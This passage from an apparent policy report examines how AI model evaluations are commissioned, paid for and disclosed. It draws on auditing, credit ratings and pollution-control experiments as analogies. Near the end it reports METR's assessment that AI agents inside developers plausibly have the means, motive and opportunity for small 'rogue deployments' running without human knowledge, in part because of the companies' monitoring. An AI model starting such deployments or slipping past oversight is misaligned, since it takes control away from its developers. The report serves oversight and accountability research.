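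Behaviour differed only a little between the two kinds of session. Players who saw the same number coordinated somewhat closer to the best outcome for the group, while those with private estimates stayed closer to the theory's prediction. Changing the payments also shifted behaviour in the predicted direction. By analogy, publishing a developer's terms for evaluators might make joint publication slightly easier, but it would not be enough on its own if the evaluators had too much to lose by publishing.

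Talking beforehand can make a much larger difference. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, gave pairs of players a safe choice worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 points if both took it and nothing otherwise. A player needed to be 80% sure that the other would take the risk before taking it too. Without communication, they almost never both took it. When one player could announce an intention first, both took the risk about half the time. When both could announce their intentions, both took it about nine times out of ten, even though the announcements weren't binding.

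Contract terms that forbid evaluators from talking to each other would thus rule out a remedy that works well in pairs. The result may not apply to evaluators who would rather a colleague took the risk, because players in this game who chose the safe option gained nothing when their partner took the risk.

The players in all these experiments also risked little money, usually about a dollar per round. Larger stakes might lead evaluators to think harder about what others will do, but they also make misjudging a colleague more harmful. The direction of the collapse in large groups is probably a better guide to evaluators' behaviour than its speed.

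### Changing who pays the auditor

Evaluators who can coordinate perfectly may still agree to stay silent if they all depend on the developer's goodwill. The best test of whether changing that dependence changes what evaluators report comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air emissions and wastewater, and reported to both the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for filing false reports.

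But factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. Those in the control group of the later experiment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were presumably saving money by not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the factories for a package of four changes and left the others under the old system:

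- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

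Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For airborne particles, they reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the re-measurements were above it. They reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the re-measurements fell. A reading in this band made a factory appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

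Across all pollutants, audits under the old system showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than re-measurement did. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest firms.

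About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty factories in the control group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

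The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They probably did so because they had the most to fear from more honest audits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better auditing might have done little to reduce pollution.

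### Which change made the difference

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, before the bonus for accuracy began, so the other three changes (random assignment, central payment and re-measurement) together had an effect without it.

When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after allowing for earlier trends. Duflo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the bonus helped. Some of the rise may have come from feedback, because the researchers also used the first year's readings to show each auditor how they would score accuracy.

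The evidence for re-measurement on its own is weaker. After the colleges re-measured one of an auditor's factories near the end of the trial, that auditor's reports on factories under the old system became more accurate. These auditors had apparently realised that someone might check their work there too.

The experiment does not separately estimate the effects of random assignment or central payment, but there are good reasons to combine them with checks. An auditor paid a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. If factories chose their auditors, one known for leniency would attract clients even with some checks. Random assignment also needs a fixed fee that covers the work, or auditors may cut corners again.

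Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They caution that two years may be too short to reveal the system's weaknesses. For example, the people who re-measure pollution might eventually collude with the auditors.

### From factories to AI models

The Gujarat trial supports paying evaluators from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of their tests. It does not show whether several evaluators can assemble a complete account, because each factory had one auditor who measured all the required pollutants. That auditor did not have to combine findings with anyone else's or wait for another auditor to publish first. The reports also went to a regulator rather than to the public.

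Re-measurement is easiest when there is a definite answer to check. A second team could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model and compare the success rates, but it would find it harder to check an evaluator's judgment that ambiguous behaviour was deceptive. In such cases, a bonus for agreeing with the second team might encourage evaluators to give the most conventional answer instead of the one they believed.

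Central payment would do little for an evaluator that takes no fee but needs the developer's permission to use an unreleased model. Such an evaluator would gain more from an outside body that could assign it to a developer and guarantee its access. Random assignment would also be harder in a small field of specialists than in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could do much the same work. Biology evaluators and hacking evaluators might need separate random draws. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and AI evaluators may need that time too.

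Better incentives for auditors made no statistically significant difference to the share of factories that filed no audit report, which was about 30% under each system in a typical year. Some of these factories had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but the results also suggest that especially dirty factories under the old system avoided filing. A developer that can refuse an assigned evaluator could avoid an unwelcome report in the same way.

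## Records from finance: joint audits, group audits and competing credit ratings

Each factory in Gujarat had one auditor, but in finance several firms often examine the same client. Two audit firms may sign one opinion on a company's accounts, or a lead auditor may rely on other firms that audit the subsidiaries. Rating agencies may each publish a rating of the same bond. The client normally pays these firms, so they face pressures similar to those on many AI evaluators.

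### Two firms, one opinion

France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966. In a joint audit, the two firms divide the work and sign one report. If they disagree, EU law requires each to give its own opinion in a separate paragraph and explain the disagreement.

Denmark had a similar rule until 2005. *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* traces both countries' joint audits to the 1930s, when they were meant to make auditors more competent and independent. In the 1980s, large audit networks tried to get around the requirement. The main French association of auditors responded with new rules whenever a form of joint audit failed. Danish firms mostly just spoke in defence of the practice, and it eroded. Danes began to call second auditors who contributed little "lunch auditors", although H2A, the French audit regulator, notes that such cases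 were apparently not widespread.

The Danish parliament voted to end the joint audit requirement in 2001, after a scandal at a listed company. According to H2A, 68% of listed companies had a single auditor in 2005, 82% in 2007 and 98% in 2019. Evidently few companies thought a second auditor was worth the money. But audits are supposed to protect investors, and management may dislike a second auditor for the same reason investors would want one.

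Among non-financial companies listed in Denmark between 2002 and 2010, those with joint audits paid higher fees but did not differ significantly from the others in abnormal accruals, which researchers often use to measure audit quality. Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting adjustments rather than cash and that a statistical model can't explain. Large ones may be a sign that managers have manipulated the figures. The measure is crude, so it could have missed a real benefit of joint audits.

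Lobo et al. (2013) cite more favourable evidence from Sweden, where companies that chose joint audits had better audits by the researchers' measures. But companies that volunteer for a second auditor may have been more careful to begin with. H3C (2022), H2A's predecessor, considers the research on cost inconclusive. It also argues that joint audits help smaller audit firms gain the expertise to compete with the largest ones. That might matter in AI evaluation, where few organisations have experience testing unreleased models.

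In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) use a theoretical model to show that pairing a big audit firm with a small one can also produce less precise evidence than using a single firm, because the two firms free-ride on each other.

A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose an auditor who gathers evidence of precision P expects to lose 1,000/P through lawsuits and lost reputation, and gathering the evidence costs P²/2. A single auditor minimises its total cost at P = 10. Now suppose two equally efficient firms split the losses equally, and the precision of their evidence adds together. Each firm has half as much to lose, but extra precision also costs it half as much because it gathers half the evidence, so their combined precision is still 10.

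If the second firm is small and its costs are four times as high, the big firm contributes 6.8 and the small one 1.7, so the total falls to about 8.5. The big firm cuts its effort because it bears only half the loss, and making up the difference would cost the small firm too much. If each firm instead stood to lose the full 1,000/P, the total would rise to about 10.8. A second auditor therefore helps more when neither firm can pass part of the blame to the other.

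Lobo and colleagues also warn that the auditors may exchange too little information and that the client may seek the more favorable of their two opinions. Both problems could arise if two AI evaluators divided the tests between them and signed a joint report. A second signature would reassure readers more if each evaluator had reviewed the other's evidence.

### One firm answers for the whole

A multinational company may have hundreds of subsidiaries, too many for one audit team, so the group's auditor relies on *component auditors*, who each examine part of the business. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, says a component can be a branch, a business unit or an office that serves several subsidiaries. Component auditors are the closest parallel in finance to evaluators who each see only part of an AI model.

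The IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards, covers group audits in *ISA 600 (Revised), Special Considerations*, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023. It requires the lead auditor to work out where in the group a serious error is most likely, decide what to examine there, and direct and review the component auditors' work. The lead auditor must then judge whether the combined evidence is enough to support an opinion on the group's accounts. The partner in charge at the lead firm is responsible for the whole audit, including the parts that other firms carried out.

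Small errors in several components can add up to a large one. Suppose an error of €10 million would matter to readers of the group's accounts. If five component auditors each ignored anything smaller, each could overlook a €4 million overstatement, and the group's profit would be €20 million too high. The standard therefore requires the lead auditor to set a limit for each component that is below the group's. Component auditors must also tell the lead auditor about every error they find unless it would be clearly trivial for the group.

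The same approach would have helped the capability and safeguard evaluators in the earlier example, who both reported nothing because of their reporting threshold. But such limits are much easier to set in accounting, where errors are measured in euros and a lead auditor can estimate what they might add up to. A dangerous capability and a weak safeguard have no common unit, so AI evaluators would probably have to pass on many more findings that seem unimportant.

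The lead auditor also needs access to the components. The IAASB's revision aimed partly to clarify what auditors should do when they can't reach a subsidiary's managers, auditors or records. ICAEW advises that if a component auditor can't communicate in English, a British lead auditor may have to arrange translation, do the work itself or insist that the client appoint another firm. If the lead auditor still can't get enough evidence about something important, auditing standards require it to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. METR's redaction statements have a similar purpose, but an audit qualification belongs to a standard set of opinions that investors and lenders know how to read.

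PwC, one of the largest audit firms, objected that the IAASB's consultation draft placed too much responsibility on the lead partner by reducing that of component auditors. PwC also wanted the board to consider when the auditors should share evidence with each other. These concerns are reasonable because a lead auditor can review only what it receives, and someone working inside a subsidiary may notice things that are left out of a summary.

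The Italian dairy group Parmalat, which collapsed in December 2003, is a notorious example of a problem missed when auditors divided the work. Deloitte audited the group, while the Italian firm of Grant Thornton audited some of its subsidiaries, including Bonlat, a Cayman Islands company whose books showed about €3.95 billion at Bank of America. A forged letter from the bank confirmed the balance, but the account did not exist.

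Deloitte relied on Grant Thornton's audit of Bonlat and accepted its conclusion that the money was there without properly checking the evidence. AI evaluators who exchanged only their conclusions could make the same mistake, for example by accepting that a safeguard works without asking which attacks the other team had tried. A lead evaluator would need to repeat the tests on which the overall conclusion most depends.

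### Choosing the best rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Bond issuers have paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, and investors read them for free. An issuer can approach several agencies and publish only the most favourable result, a practice called rating shopping. Tom McGuire, a former executive at the rating agency Moody's, described how banks did this: "The banks pay only if [the ratings agency] delivers the desired rating."

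Issuers who shop for the most favorable rating can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume that each agency's estimate is correct on average. Estimates for simple assets are so similar that issuers gain little by choosing among them, but estimates for complex assets differ more, so the highest is likely to be much too high.

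Suppose that each agency rates a bond on a 100-point scale, and that its error is equally likely to take any value between −s and +s. The best of n independent ratings is then too high by an average of

s × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

The better of two ratings is on average 1 point too high for a simple bond with s = 3 and 10 points too high for a complex one with s = 30. For the complex bond, the best of five ratings is on average 20 points too high. Investors could allow for this if they knew how many ratings the issuer had obtained, just as readers of selected test results need to know how many tests there were.

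This helps explain why inflated ratings became a problem only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for ratings for decades, but the securities had become more complex. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition among agencies would make the bias worse. Letting investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse.

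In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model rating agencies that may understate risk to win business. Issuers buy only the ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition can then make the market less efficient, because it gives issuers more agencies to shop among. Ratings are more likely to be inflated in booms and when more investors take them at face value.

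AI evaluations seem at least as open to shopping as ratings of complex securities. Evaluators use different methods, and their judgements of ambiguous behaviour may differ widely. A developer that could see the results before choosing which evaluations to mention would have many chances to find a reassuring result. It would have fewer if each evaluator covered a different risk, because a good result on hacking can't replace a missing one on biology.

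### When a third agency grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch, a third agency, expanded quickly from the late 1990s, but much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share of ratings rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became a poorer guide to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as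 those it rated safer. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn tested several alternative explanations, including that Fitch simply grew in industries where ratings were already rising or defaults were hard to predict. They allowed for fixed differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year. Fitch's growth was not related to industry profits or to demand for debt, and accounting data predicted defaults no worse where competition was strong. They also used Fitch's 1995 share of each industry to predict its later growth there, so that later events could not have influenced the prediction.

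Ordinary rating shopping is an unlikely cause. Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers had little chance to leave out an unfavourable rating. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation may be the reason. An agency gives up some revenue today by being strict, partly to protect its future profits. If competition reduces those profits, a good reputation is worth less.

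Later work makes the finding less secure. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of corporate ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share, even though DBRS itself seemed relatively lenient. The study also found that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

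Competition therefore does not always inflate ratings, but it does not reliably correct inflated ones either. Its effect on AI evaluators probably depends on whether developers or someone else chooses them.

### An open door that few agencies used

After the financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to make it easier for outsiders to check the agencies that issuers had hired. Its Rule 17g-5 covers structured products, which are securities backed by pools of loans or other assets. The SEC, in *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019), describes how it works:

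- A hired agency keeps a list of the structured products it is currently rating on a password-protected website and gives other registered agencies free access.
- The issuer promises to post everything it gives the hired agency on another website, at the same time.
- An agency that nobody has hired can see this material after certifying that it will use it only to determine or monitor ratings.

The SEC hoped that agencies without a contract would publish unsolicited ratings. These might expose an inflated rating from the hired agency, and fear of exposure might help that agency resist pressure from the issuer. The rule addressed a conflict of interest by giving rivals the same evidence, so it is one of the closest real tests of whether access alone is enough to produce a second opinion.

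By most accounts, very few agencies took the opportunity. In 2018 an industry group told the SEC that hardly any unhired agencies had asked to see the websites, and the SEC instructed its staff to investigate whether the rule was effective. Kane (2020), then the SEC's director of credit ratings, asked publicly in *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* whether the rule was fulfilling its purpose. In November 2025, three trade groups, CREFC, MBA and SIFMA, reported in their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* that they knew of no unsolicited rating under the rule since it took effect in 2010, and of no investor who had asked for one. The groups represent companies that bear the cost of posting, and they want the SEC to abolish the duty to post. But an unsolicited rating is useful only if investors hear about it, so the groups would probably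 have noticed if there had been many.

The rule gave unhired agencies evidence but no income. An agency would have had to pay analysts to study a complex security, and might have annoyed an issuer that could hire it later. An agency that looked at ten or more securities in a year also had to rate at least 10% of them, so it could not just look through them for suspicious cases. A small agency could expect its ratings to get little attention, because the three largest agencies had issued about 95% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2018, and many investors accepted ratings only from agencies named in their guidelines.

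According to *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*, the SEC's staff observed that some agencies had published unsolicited commentary on their rivals' ratings. Kane asked whether agencies should be allowed to use the confidential websites for such commentary. Commentary costs less to produce than a full rating, so a short note pointing out a weak assumption could be worth publishing even where a full rating would not be.

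Sharing the evidence may still have helped the agencies that issuers did hire. Kevin Duignan, Fitch's head of structured finance, welcomed the fact that the agencies were "all getting the same information" (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics*, 2013). This made it harder for an issuer to give one agency a more flattering account than another.

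It also had drawbacks. The SEC's 2024 *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* estimated that compliance cost about $14 million a year, mostly for posting updates on some 9,250 existing deals. The trade groups add that because issuers must post what they tell agencies orally, they often replace quick conversations with slow written exchanges. A similar duty for AI developers might discourage the informal conversations from which embedded evaluators learn a good deal.

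An equivalent rule for AI might get more use, because some evaluators are nonprofits that want more access than developers give them and don't depend on selling each report. But they would still need staff, computing power and permission to publish. Opening a model to every qualified evaluator would also be a greater security risk than posting loan documents to a few registered agencies.

### Where AI evaluation differs

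Auditors have agreed on much of what counts as adequate evidence. Two firms may disagree about the value of a doubtful loan, but they use the same accounting rules and auditing standards. AI evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding when a series of failed attacks shows that a safeguard is adequate. A lead evaluator could gather all the reports and still have no accepted way to judge whether they were sufficient.

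Finance also provides clearer evidence of who was wrong than AI evaluation does. Becker and Milbourn could compare ratings with later defaults, and Bank of America could state that Parmalat's account did not exist. If an AI model causes no disaster, its evaluators may have judged it correctly, or a real danger may not yet have led to harm. AI evaluators therefore find it harder to earn a reputation for accuracy, and may sooner become known for being easy to work with.

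Careless auditors can face lawsuits and professional penalties. Deloitte, for example, paid Parmalat $149 million in 2007 to settle a claim over its audits. This liability gives a lead auditor a strong reason to ask what the component auditors have left out. Rating agencies have traditionally faced less liability because American courts often treated ratings as opinions. AI evaluators are usually responsible only for their own reports, and may not be legally answerable to the public even for those, so nobody may be responsible for a danger that neither of two reports covers.

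An audit also has to end in an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Listed companies generally need that opinion, so an auditor who refuses to give a clean one can cause the client serious trouble. AI evaluators mostly publish separate reports on different subjects, and a developer can often release its model even if the evaluators aren't satisfied. Requiring a joint opinion would force someone to decide whether the separate findings support an overall conclusion, but it could also hide disagreement unless dissenting evaluators had the right to explain their views in the report, as joint auditors in the EU do.

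## Who tests frontier models, who pays, and what is published

Researchers have to rely on what developers and evaluators choose to publish to work out how much outside testing takes place. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders.

Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves, and outsiders account for the other 166 or so, just over two per system card. The same outside organisations work with several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The rest of the funding comes mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found significantly more concentration than chance would produce. Evaluators who rely on the same few sources are less independent of each other than their number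 suggests, even if no funder influences their findings.

The 68% internal share could be too high or too low, because it counts only evaluations that developers mentioned. The true share would be 57% if they left out 100 outside evaluations, or 84% if they left out 500 of their own.

Developers usually call all outside testers "third parties", but *FLARE-AI* (2026) reserves that term for independent evaluators and calls contracted ones second parties. Independent evaluators can do more once a model is public. METR's list of its evaluations, which appears alongside *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, marks recent reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships and a 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". Outsiders supply much of the evidence on some subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*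 compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 outside sources on such subjects and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

### What developers say about access

System cards often leave out the terms on which outsiders tested a model. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers about those terms, and five replied. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it grades developers on safety. The table combines the developers' answers with what the institute found in system cards. CAISI is the US government's counterpart to UK AISI.

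| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Longest continuous access | How findings reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Evaluators' reports after review, OpenAI's excerpts and summaries; some findings stay internal |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 2 to 3 weeks | Google DeepMind's own summary |
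| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not stated | Evaluators' reports after review, Anthropic's summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight, including Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and Scale AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned | – | – |

Apollo Research tested models for three of these developers, and it also tested one for Anthropic in late 2025. Irregular, which tests hacking skills, and SecureBio, which tests biological ones, each worked for two. An evaluator with four clients depends less on each one than an evaluator with a single client does. But few other frontier developers could replace a lost client, and each may notice how the evaluator treats its rivals.

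OpenAI and Meta let some testers use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer even harmful requests. Google DeepMind removed the filters around its model but did not report providing a helpful-only version. All three companies capped testers' queries, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers. Google DeepMind's longest test was shorter than its longest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lasted three to five weeks according to an earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute.

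The timing of the tests also matters. OpenAI said that outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5.5 after it was already in broad use inside the company, so their results came too late to inform the decision to use it there. Meta said that its outside tests came before such use. Even an early test of a model may reveal little about the company that developed it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge internal safeguards.

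These are the developers' own statements, and the institute could not verify them. Developers may also read the questions loosely. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked one developer whether independent organisations had tested its model before release. The developer ticked "yes", then explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name.

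### What counts as a financial tie

OpenAI's assurance that pay does not depend on results also appears in the 2025 survey, and Google DeepMind gave a similar assurance in 2026. Neither covers future contracts.

The 2026 survey also covered evaluators' ties to the developer. OpenAI named only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties and no material commercial dependency. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. OpenAI does not consider the model credit it gives assessors a financial incentive, because they use it mainly for the evaluations. That is reasonable if the concern is income, but assessors may still depend on the credit to do their work.

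Other developers said less. Anthropic did not specify whether its evaluators had financial ties to it. The question asked for organisations without financial ties to the developer, but Meta's list includes Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. A reader who saw only the number of outside testers would count Scale AI and a government institute as equally independent.

### Who writes the published account

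An evaluator with permission to publish may still have little say in the version most people read. OpenAI agrees on some excerpts with evaluators and lets them fact-check any summary before release, but it has the final say over its system cards. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its summaries. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, its staff rated the severity of the harms in the material that outside testers submitted, and wrote the reports. An evaluator in that position supplies evidence without publicly stating a conclusion.

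OpenAI was the only developer to say that some findings remain internal. It said this was because evaluators preferred it, particularly in some government testing by CAISI and UK AISI. The public cannot tell whether these institutes have withheld only hazardous details or also a conclusion that readers need.

### Why developers invite outsiders

Developers do not always hire outsiders to check a safety claim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body on its member companies' practices, describes three purposes:

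- **Confirmation.** Outsiders check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or examining whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion.
- **Robustness.** Outsiders apply methods of their own, or try to break the safeguards.
- **Supplementation.** Outsiders provide expertise or staff time that the developer lacks.

Someone hired for supplementation is more like a contractor than a critic. For example, OpenAI asked experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI used their scores in its assessment, which it described in its system cards.

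A complete public account most needs someone to examine how all the evidence supports the overall conclusion, but this seems to be rare. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations for nine flagship models and found no mention of any. METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports comes closer, though it concerns the company's wider risks more than the tests of a single model.

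According to the Frontier Model Forum, checks are difficult partly because few organisations are qualified to do them. Rerunning a test also requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and sharing these may reveal company secrets. Evaluators also lack common technical standards, so they design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare. Publishing every report in full would not remove these differences.

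### Whether developers visibly respond

If a published finding led a developer to fix a problem, the public should sometimes be able to see the connection. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for such connections in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, it classified 211 as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

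Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one case involved binding action.

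The definition of a response requires explicit attribution, because without it a researcher can't tell whether a company acted on an outside report or had already planned the change. But this means that a company that quietly fixes a problem counts as not having responded. Companies visibly responded to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. If they had also quietly fixed 50 of the others, the true rate would be 42%. The 14% figure measures only how often the public can trace a response, so it can't establish how often companies ignore warnings.

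The sample creates further uncertainty. It includes academic work, which developers may treat differently from tests they commissioned. It leaves out problems that an evaluator reported privately and the developer fixed without either of them publishing it, which makes developers look less responsive than they are. It also leaves out warnings that a developer ignored and suppressed, which has the opposite effect.

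It takes a company little effort to show readers how it responded to outside assessors. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it. It asked outside assessors to review the methods instead of repeating the experiment, which was too large for most of them to run. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

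### Why the missing part distorts the estimate

The public record can show which evaluators a developer named, what it quoted from them, and sometimes that it removed something. Evaluations that nobody mentioned and findings omitted without a note don't appear in it. Any estimate of the disclosure gap (the share of evaluations whose findings the public doesn't fully see) is therefore based on an incomplete total.

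Suppose a developer commissions ten outside evaluations. Six appear in the system card, one of them with a note that the developer removed an important finding. The other four are never published. A reader of the card would estimate that one in six evaluations (17%) is missing or incomplete, when the actual figure is five in ten (50%).

This estimate also makes secretive developers look better. The developer could reduce the measured gap to zero by deleting the note, which would leave readers knowing less. Acknowledging the other four evaluations without publishing their findings would tell readers more but raise the measured gap to 50%. In its survey answers, for example, OpenAI described its publication arrangements in more detail than any other developer, and as a result is the only one that has acknowledged keeping some findings internal. The others may also have unpublished findings.

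The unpublished evaluations may also have worse results than the published ones, as the theories of disclosure would predict. Suppose one of the six published evaluations and three of the four unpublished ones found a serious problem. Readers would see problems in 17% of evaluations, when the true figure was 40%. They could not work out the true figure from the six alone, because the correction depends on how the developer chose what to leave out.

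However, an evaluation can be missing for reasons other than a developer blocking an unwelcome report. METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5; according to OpenAI, METR lacked the capacity and prioritized a longer-term assessment of the company. Counting every removed passage as a gap would also overstate what is missing, because a complete disclosure can leave out instructions that would help an attacker.

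A better estimate requires a total from a source other than system cards. Evaluators could help by publishing lists of their work. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs capability tests, lists paid projects for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the EU's AI Office, though it may omit those worth less than $30,000. Such lists would show that an engagement took place, but less about its conditions, because OpenAI's sample contract treats its own terms as confidential. Under another excerpt from OpenAI's agreements, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Researchers might then be able to reconstruct part of what evaluators knew, but the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

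## METR's reports: one evaluator, four companies, and the redactions at Anthropic

METR publishes more about the terms of its work than most evaluators do. Those terms varied a good deal between October 2025 and November 2026, even with a single developer. Its reports therefore show what an evaluator can tell the public once a developer gives up its veto, and what the developer can still withhold.

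### One evaluator, four companies

In a progress report, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, not model by model, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot of this plan. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the work went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, the use and monitoring of AI inside the company, and the pace of progress.
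2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. A week before publication it sent the companies a draft, as a notice and not as a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to grow substantially within months.

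A rogue deployment needs all three conditions at once, just as the harm in the earlier example needed both a dangerous capability and a failing safeguard. If a different evaluator had examined each of the agents' abilities, their tendencies and the companies' monitoring, none could have reached METR's conclusion alone. METR avoided this problem by examining all three itself.

But pooling evidence about four companies differs from having several evaluators pool evidence about one model. A flaw in METR's methods could have distorted its judgement of all four companies, with no second evaluator to notice. Evidence can also stay scattered within a single organisation. Under METR's February 2026 confidentiality rules, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model could see its outputs, and staff referred to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Such rules protect against leaks,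 but an organisation that follows them still needs someone who is allowed to read all the evidence.

### What the companies' cooperation cost

The pilot agreements gave no company the right to approve the public report. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval, which let a company block publication.

Even though there was no veto, METR needed the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges that this need affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

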